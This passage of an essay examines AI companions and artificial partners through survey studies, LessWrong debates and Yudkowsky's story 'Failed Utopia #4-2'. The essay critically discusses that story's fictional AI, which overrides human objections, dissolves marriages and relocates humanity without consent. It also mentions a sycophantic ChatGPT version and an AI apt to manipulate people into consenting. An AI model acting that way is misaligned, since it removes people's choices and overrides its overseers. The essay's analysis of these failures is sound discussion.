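About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet some said that during the ban they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. So a machine can replace a little human contact even when nobody wants it as a companion. The same might happen to Nazgulnarsil's couple if they started taking small troubles to the holodeck instead of to each other.

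The evidence on longer use is observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of engagement. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links (0.17 × 0.14) shows that the part of the association between engagement and well-being that runs through human contact is tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations.

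The chatbots may not have caused even that. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots reduced it or whether people with little company turned to chatbots. They corrected statistically for the 63 percent who dropped out, but no correction can fully recover what those people would have reported.

The same survey also bears on the hoverjet. Of the 439 people who came back to it, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI within a year or so. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to stay.

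Zhang and colleagues also point out that a person who gives time to an AI takes it from family, partners and friends, who lose that person's company without having chosen to. The case for happy separation leaves out this loss. Their study didn't measure it, because they surveyed users and not the people around them.

### Lovers, and better lovers

Very few of these participants had artificial lovers. In the Character.AI survey, under 4 percent of the continuing users, about a dozen people, described the chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner. Interviews give more detail about people in such relationships, but they can't establish cause and effect. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people with romantic AI partners, and proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. If so, an average effect near zero could hide large benefits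 to some people and harm to others.

According to earlier research reviewed in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), loneliness, isolation and dissatisfaction with human relationships are among the main reasons people start romances with AI companions. People in these romances were probably lonelier than others to begin with, so comparing the two groups is risky. The review also mentions AI companions that propose marriage or simulate pregnancy. These companions copy human romance, which makes them very unlike the strange and superior partners Steppenwolf had in mind.

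No trial of a present-day chatbot could settle the 2009 argument. Steppenwolf's partner would have a body and be better company than any human, so a null result for Replika is almost no evidence about her. Three weeks is also too short to show what someone would do over twenty years, let alone a million. And a trial that gives chatbots to some people and not to others can't show what happens when everyone has one and fewer humans are looking for love.

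Measures of well-being cannot fully test Yudkowsky's objection to artificial partners. Suppose a future trial found that people with perfect catgirls were happy, sociable and not at all lonely. That would refute his fear that men and women will drift apart, but he could accept every result and still say these people had lost something, because he thinks it matters whether anyone loves them back.

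### The 2023 debate

In 2023, LessWrong users argued about whether governments should regulate AI partners. A writer who worked for a company that makes coaching chatbots had defended chatbot romance, arguing that it would be worse than a good human relationship but better than a bad one, and that it might help people find human partners. The writer suggested that emotional needs work somewhat like hunger. A starving person thinks only of food, and in the writer's view, someone whose worst loneliness has eased can approach others without desperation. One user had said that the support he got from a chatbot made him want to support his wife in the same way.

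The results from Zhao and colleagues count slightly against the hunger theory. If AI eased loneliness and freed people to socialize, removing it should have made them lonelier, but they became less lonely. However, most participants were using AI for work, and a lonely person with an AI companion might respond differently.

A commenter called Raemon replied that chatbots in 2023 were the wrong thing to judge, because within five or ten years they would have faces and voices and be much more intelligent. Raemon predicted that fewer people would then look for human mates, and that those who did would have a smaller pool to choose from and might expect relationships to be easier. Raemon referred readers to the Fun Theory Sequence for more on these worries. The defender expected companies to compete by being good for their users, while Raemon expected them to compete for attention, as Facebook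 had.

By 2025 the defender had become more pessimistic, after reading about users' thousands of glowing reviews of an absurdly flattering version of ChatGPT. The defender now worried that a surprisingly large share of people might sincerely believe a flattering chatbot was good for them. Social disapproval, which discourages some bad habits, might then have little effect.

The proposal for regulation went much further than Yudkowsky, who would not impose his wish for unity on others. Its author saw a 75 percent chance that unregulated AI partners would do damage comparable to social media's, and wanted to bar companies from signing up anyone under 30, with exceptions for some psychiatric conditions and for people whose therapists recommended an AI partner. In the post's example, a young man fails at dating and falls in love with an AI. A year later he leaves it, finds real women dull and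 unreliable by comparison, and eventually goes back to it. The author feared that many such men would never have children, lowering birth rates further.

The story is a serious reply to the hoverjet because the man does get out, then finds he no longer wants what is outside. But it is fiction, and the author offered no data on how often this would happen. Several readers were angry. One asked why frustrated young men should suffer for the sake of the birth rate when nobody proposed taking romantic novels away from young women. Others objected that people might have both an AI partner and a human one, or raise children with a friend while loving an AI.

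The exemption for patients was also a problem. One commenter put the rate of depression among Americans aged 12 to 17 at about 20 percent, so the rule would let in many of the most vulnerable teenagers while keeping out healthy adults of 29. The author's best point was that companies should have to show in long experiments that their products don't harm young people before selling them to millions. People could support that rule without agreeing on how anyone ought to love, but the experiments would take years, and the product would have changed by the time they ended.

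### "Varieties of Doom"

In November 2025 a LessWrong writer known as jdp took the theme well beyond romance in the essay "Varieties of Doom", which links to Yudkowsky's. It divides the fear of AI into seven layers, and the outermost is "existential ennui", the sense that the social world is ending. In jdp's account, machines can take over people's jobs and also the emotional roles they play for one another. Eventually there might be no human desire that another human satisfies better than a machine does.

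Steppenwolf and jdp both imagine partners far better than humans. Steppenwolf saw them as a benefit that people might be foolish to refuse, whereas jdp considers what it would be like to be the inferior human. Even if the machine were wise and generous, people would have to live with their own inferiority, perhaps alone, since everybody else would also prefer the machine's company. A man might be delighted with his catgirl and still be hurt that his friends no longer wanted his company.

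The essay's second theme is the loss of the future that LessWrong's readers had hoped for. Here jdp uses Reedspacer's Lower Bound against them, arguing that people who treat volcanoes and catgirls as the minimum may find that the real minimum is bare subsistence. In that case, the choice between human and artificial lovers would be a luxury.

For the first layer, jdp describes a remedy from the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, in which a superintelligence hides its superiority by giving each person a new circle of friends. Those friends are made to order, but they have minds, so they are not catgirls in Yudkowsky's sense.

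## Sentient partners and the story "Failed Utopia #4-2"

Some of Yudkowsky's first readers expected people to want sentient partners from the start. A commenter, Kaj, agreed that a world of mindless lovers would be a problem but doubted that many people would choose them. Kaj thought most would prefer a sentient companion, and that even for someone who wanted a companion that only appeared sentient, making a sentient one would probably be easiest. Such companions would think much as humans do, have lives beyond being somebody's mate, and join society like anyone else, so the sexes would not drift apart into two species. Kaj allowed that people who wanted devoted slaves might split off, but thought they would be few. Grant mostly agreed, and added that designing a partner would often work better than looking for one by trial and error.

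Making the partner sentient avoids most of the argument in *Interpersonal Entanglement*. Her mind is as complicated as her lover's, and when he sympathizes with her, she really has feelings. Yudkowsky could still object that she is tailored to one man, but tailoring needn't make her simple. When a commenter, Anissimov, complained that the partners in "Failed Utopia #4-2" seemed to have no hobbies besides washing dishes, another reader replied that Anissimov's own partner would have hobbies because Anissimov would want her to. A third reader said that knowing she was made for him would ruin it, however strong-willed she was. A designer can do little to meet that objection, because it is about her origin.

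A designed partner may also be less valuable than she sounds. A commenter called blacktrance compared love to dinner, since many different meals leave a person completely full and many different people might make someone as happy as a relationship can. If so, a designed partner would greatly help people who can't find a good match but do little for those who already have one.

### Making someone to suit someone else

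In the essay, Yudkowsky set aside the objections to sentient partners. He had written about two of them at the end of December 2008, though he was discussing AI in general, not lovers.

One problem with creating sentient partners is that a person can't be uncreated. In *Can't Unbirth a Child*, Yudkowsky imagines a sentient AI that creates trillions of others. They are peaceful, support themselves and can be happy or sad, but they care strongly about making giant cheesecakes. Then they sue for the vote. Humans must either rule over a huge majority of people with equal moral claims or let most of the galaxy be used for cheesecake. Yudkowsky's only advice is not to create them. He also imagines someone mixing human genes into chimpanzees and producing rather dull people who have allies but no friends. By the time humanity knows how to do better, these people want to stay as they are and have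 a right to do so.

A lover made to order would be in much the same position. Yudkowsky's friend lost interest in catgirls within two years. He could have switched off a mindless one, but a sentient partner would still be there, built to love a man who no longer wanted her. If every existing adult took one designed partner, half of all adults would be people whose desires someone else had chosen, and they would presumably vote. Kaj found it reassuring that they would be full members of society, but that also makes creating them a much more serious decision.

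The natural defence of creating a sentient partner is that she would be glad to exist. Nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing, and most people don't hold this against their parents. One reader suggested making the match symmetrical, so that the man was also the best possible partner for her, which would answer the charge that he was using her. But her gladness is weaker evidence than a child's, because her maker chose it, whereas parents can't decide in advance whom their daughter will love. The maker of a contented slave could also cite the slave's gladness. A decent designer would at least leave the partner able to fall out of love and go, but the more freedom she has, the less advantage she offers the man over a woman he might have met.

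Yudkowsky's advice about irreversible acts favours the nonsentient catgirl, since "What you make nonsentient, can always be made sentient later." But he also advises that love is better with a partner who has a mind, so only someone who already exists would satisfy both pieces of advice.

Anyone who wanted a catgirl for this reason would have to be sure that she really had no mind. In *Nonperson Predicates*, posted a day before the piece on unbirthing, Yudkowsky considers an AI that tries to predict what people do. Its most accurate model of a human might be detailed enough to be a person. An AI that tried out billions of such models and discarded the wrong ones would be killing people each time it changed its mind. To prevent this, he wanted a test P with the following property:

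P(x) = 1 if x is a person

P(x) = 0 or 1 if x is not a person

The test must never return 0 for a person, so a result of 0 proves that something is not a person. It may return 1 for anything, including a thermostat, so a result of 1 doesn't settle the question. A test that always returns 1 meets this definition but is useless, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no better one.

A catgirl's maker would need the test to return 0. But her behaviour is lifelike by definition, so she is the sort of thing a cautious test would flag, and if Kaj is right about the easiest way to imitate sentience, the flag would often be correct. Searching for an ideal partner carries the same risk, because an AI that simulated a million candidates in detail to find the best one for a particular man might create and destroy a million people.

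### The genie and its precautions

"Failed Utopia #4-2" begins with Stephen Grass waking in a stone cell. His body is younger, he has regained a fingertip he lost long ago, and his wedding ring is gone. The most beautiful woman he has ever met is crying in the corner. She tells him she is a conscious person of flesh and blood, and was born five minutes ago. A withered figure appears and explains what has happened.

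The figure is an AI whose programmer raised it in secret and gave it one goal, that people should be happy, "for he thought all other wishes contained within it". He knew the old tales of wishes gone wrong, so he added 107 precautions. For example, the AI must never want to lie, and above all it must never want to tamper with anyone's mind. It then became immensely powerful in about three hours.

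The AI reasons that the statistical sex problem keeps men and women from making each other as happy as possible. Solving the problem would mean changing minds, which the AI will not do, so it creates new people to fit the minds that already exist. Stephen would never willingly break his promises to his wife, Helen, so the AI breaks up the marriage for him. It moves all the men to a habitable Mars and all the women somewhere far away, with partners of their own. It also ends ageing and prevents killing. It expects humanity to be considerably happier within about a week.

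Stephen protests, but none of the AI's precautions stops it from acting over people's objections. The programmer knew that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, and apparently saw no reason to give them a veto. The AI knows how humans would have wanted it programmed. In the terms of Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, it can work out humanity's volition but has no motive to follow it.

As one precaution, the AI must die once 90 percent of humanity has asked it to. When Stephen asks, the figure is 89.8 percent. The AI vanishes a moment later, but its changes remain. Stephen walks out under the stars, sees the Earth as a blue spark and vomits on the new grass.

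The rule works only because everyone votes while they are still furious. One reader thought the story would be more disturbing if the count had stalled below 90 percent and then fallen as people grew comfortable. That could have happened within days, according to the AI's forecast. Another reader noticed that 90 percent of the species must include many young children, and wondered whether the AI had done something worse that the story doesn't show, such as abandoning them on Earth. Yudkowsky wrote the story in one night, so he may not have thought about the children.

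The ban on tampering with minds causes much of the harm, though it looks like the wisest precaution. The AI follows Yudkowsky's rule of changing environments before minds, but with no sense of proportion, and rebuilds the solar system to avoid making a few small changes to people's minds. As one commenter pointed out, it still changes people's desires indirectly, since a man who lives for decades with a perfect lover will come to want different things.

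The goal is also wrong, for a reason Yudkowsky had given in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Stephen cares about Helen herself, apart from any happiness she brings, but the AI treats her as a source of happiness and replaces her with a better source.

The new woman is a "verthandi", named after a Norse goddess of fate. Yudkowsky insisted in the comments that "a verthandi is not a catgirl", and joked that readers could tell she was sentient because she had no cat ears. He imagined that verthandi had different personalities, and that one rejected by a man would move on. He also asked readers to have some sympathy for her, since she had come into existence five minutes earlier, without a name, in the middle of somebody else's catastrophe. One reader guessed that the AI had deliberately made her frantic for Stephen's benefit, because he would have found a calm woman creepy.

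### Better than 2009?

Many readers liked the story's world. Wegrzanowski called it "an epic improvement" on the present and wondered whether Yudkowsky was just afraid of anything strange. Yudkowsky had himself written in *Eutopia is Scary* that a really good future would frighten people. Wegrzanowski's one suggestion was to turn the verthandi into catgirls. The AI would then no longer be creating people to order, but the change would bring back everything Yudkowsky had objected to the day before in *Interpersonal Entanglement*.

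Yudkowsky was a little shocked, and wondered whether readers were being contrary and would have attacked the same world if the story had been called "Successful Utopia #4-2". But he soon admitted that he would probably press a button to swap our world for the story's, because people were dying and the change would allow more time to build a better AI. He liked another reader's word for such a place, "mehtopia". He also said the story was far too optimistic as a forecast, since most programmers this stupid would kill everyone. In 2016 he compared worrying about strong AI's effect on sexual relationships to worrying about trade between the United States and China if the Moon hit the Earth.

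People who prefer Mars to 2009 may mostly be choosing youth and safety. The AI could have provided both and left Helen where she was, so Mars should be compared with a world of healthy, ageless people who are still married to each other. The case for Mars over that world depends on the verthandi and on the force used to introduce them.

Two variations from the comments help separate these. In one, an AI adds verthandi and their male counterparts to an otherwise unchanged Earth, where people can love them or not. The reader who proposed this thought it would merely double the number of genders and benefit everyone. In the other, from a commenter called Jiro, the AI creates nobody, but works out that everyone would be happier with a different human partner, so it breaks up every couple and keeps the old partners far apart. Jiro's world seems nearly as bad as the original, while the one with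 voluntary verthandi seems much better. Most of the horror on Mars therefore comes from coercion, which makes the story weak evidence against sentient designed partners as such. The worries about making a person to order still apply, but Stephen's misery adds little to them.

### What people will want later

One early commenter said everyone in the story would be deliriously happy two weeks later, and asked what Stephen would think after a year or a decade. Another reader called this commenter Robin, so it was almost certainly Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-blogger. Someone replied that Stephen would think much like a wirehead, a person with a wire in the brain's pleasure centre.

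The commenter nazgulnarsil saw little harm in a few decades of separation, since men and women could get back together once they had rebuilt their technology. Z. M. Davis answered that the most horrifying part was that they wouldn't choose to, because by the time anyone could build a spaceship, they would be too happy to use it. Davis doubted that anyone could sulk for twenty years, even if everything they currently cared about depended on it, and promised twenty dollars to Yudkowsky's institute. Another reader saw nothing horrifying in this, and said that people from the twelfth century would probably pity us too.

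Years later, Davis wrote a reply to this younger self. Davis called the story's world a huge Kaldor-Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, though not a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Davis thought the younger self had failed to notice this for political reasons, since someone who hoped for looser gender roles and less conflict between the sexes had a motive to look as horrified as possible.

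That may well explain the tone of the first comment, but it doesn't refute the comment. A woman whose husband dies in a war may remarry and be happier than before, and nobody would expect her to approve of the war. Stephen could be delighted with his new life in ten years and still think the AI had wronged him. The Kaldor-Hicks test also fits the case badly, because the winner and the loser are often the same man at different times, and the earlier one can't collect compensation.

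Alicorn raised a simpler objection, that people also love parents, children and friends of the other sex. Alicorn expected to miss a father for decades, whatever lover the AI supplied. Another reader thought a verthandi could bring a new social network with her, but it wouldn't include Alicorn's father. The AI also sends away Stephen's daughter, Lisa, along with her mother, although a perfect lover neither replaces a daughter nor competes with one.

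The AI did not need to do this, even on its own terms. To part couples, it only had to send one spouse to each planet, regardless of sex. Lisa could then have stayed with her father. Dividing humanity into men and women suits Yudkowsky's theme much better than it suits the AI's goal.

### The missing people

In 2013 a reader called SamLL criticized the story on related grounds, saying it seemed to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that nobody wants anything from the other gender except romance. Even a five-year-old, SamLL wrote, would ask about "my friends who are girls". Neither Stephen nor the AI mentions a female colleague or a woman he plays board games with, yet readers were calling the result a utopia. SamLL would recommend Yudkowsky's collected posts only with large disclaimers.

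A gay reader replied that a short scene about one straight man had no natural place to mention the gay men, who might be living in pleasure domes on Titan. Another defender said the AI's blindness was the whole point, because the story is about a machine its maker got almost right. The scene lasts perhaps ten minutes, and Stephen spends it in shock, so he naturally thinks of his wife first.

This is a fair defence of Stephen, but it works less well for the AI, which can predict every argument he will make and must know that some men love men. An AI that wanted everyone to be happy would have noticed them, so the omission is more likely Yudkowsky's than the AI's. One commenter took the logic of separation further and concluded that each gay person would need a private planet, because any group of gay men might contain a couple. Another reader noted that SamLL had also objected to "The Opposite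 Sex", a post Yudkowsky wrote in his own voice, which can't be blamed on a fictional AI.

### Friends made to order

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 novella by a LessWrong user called Iceman, the AI asks for consent first. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its *My Little Pony* series. Hanna, the head of the game studio, builds an AI version of the ponies' Princess Celestia with a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and with their full consent. People upload their minds and become ponies, and each gets the sentient friends that jdp described, made to be perfect company for that particular pony.

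This AI avoids two of the mistakes made on Mars. It serves people's values and not just their happiness, so a man who cared more about his wife than about being happy should have a better chance of keeping her. It also needs his agreement, although an AI that understands him completely will probably know how to get it, and the friends can't agree to being created.

Kaj had expected designed people to join a society shared by everyone. Here they form a separate society around each human, who has little reason to meet other humans. Nobody need be lonely, and every friendship can be with a real mind, but humans are more completely separated from one another than in Yudkowsky's story.

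Readers again disagreed about whether this was a nightmare. According to jdp, the novella is nominally horror, but it mainly makes people want to live in its world. Yudkowsky disliked that world, which puzzled at least one of his readers. The pony friends have minds and the humans consent, so his distaste must have come from something other than mindless partners or open force.
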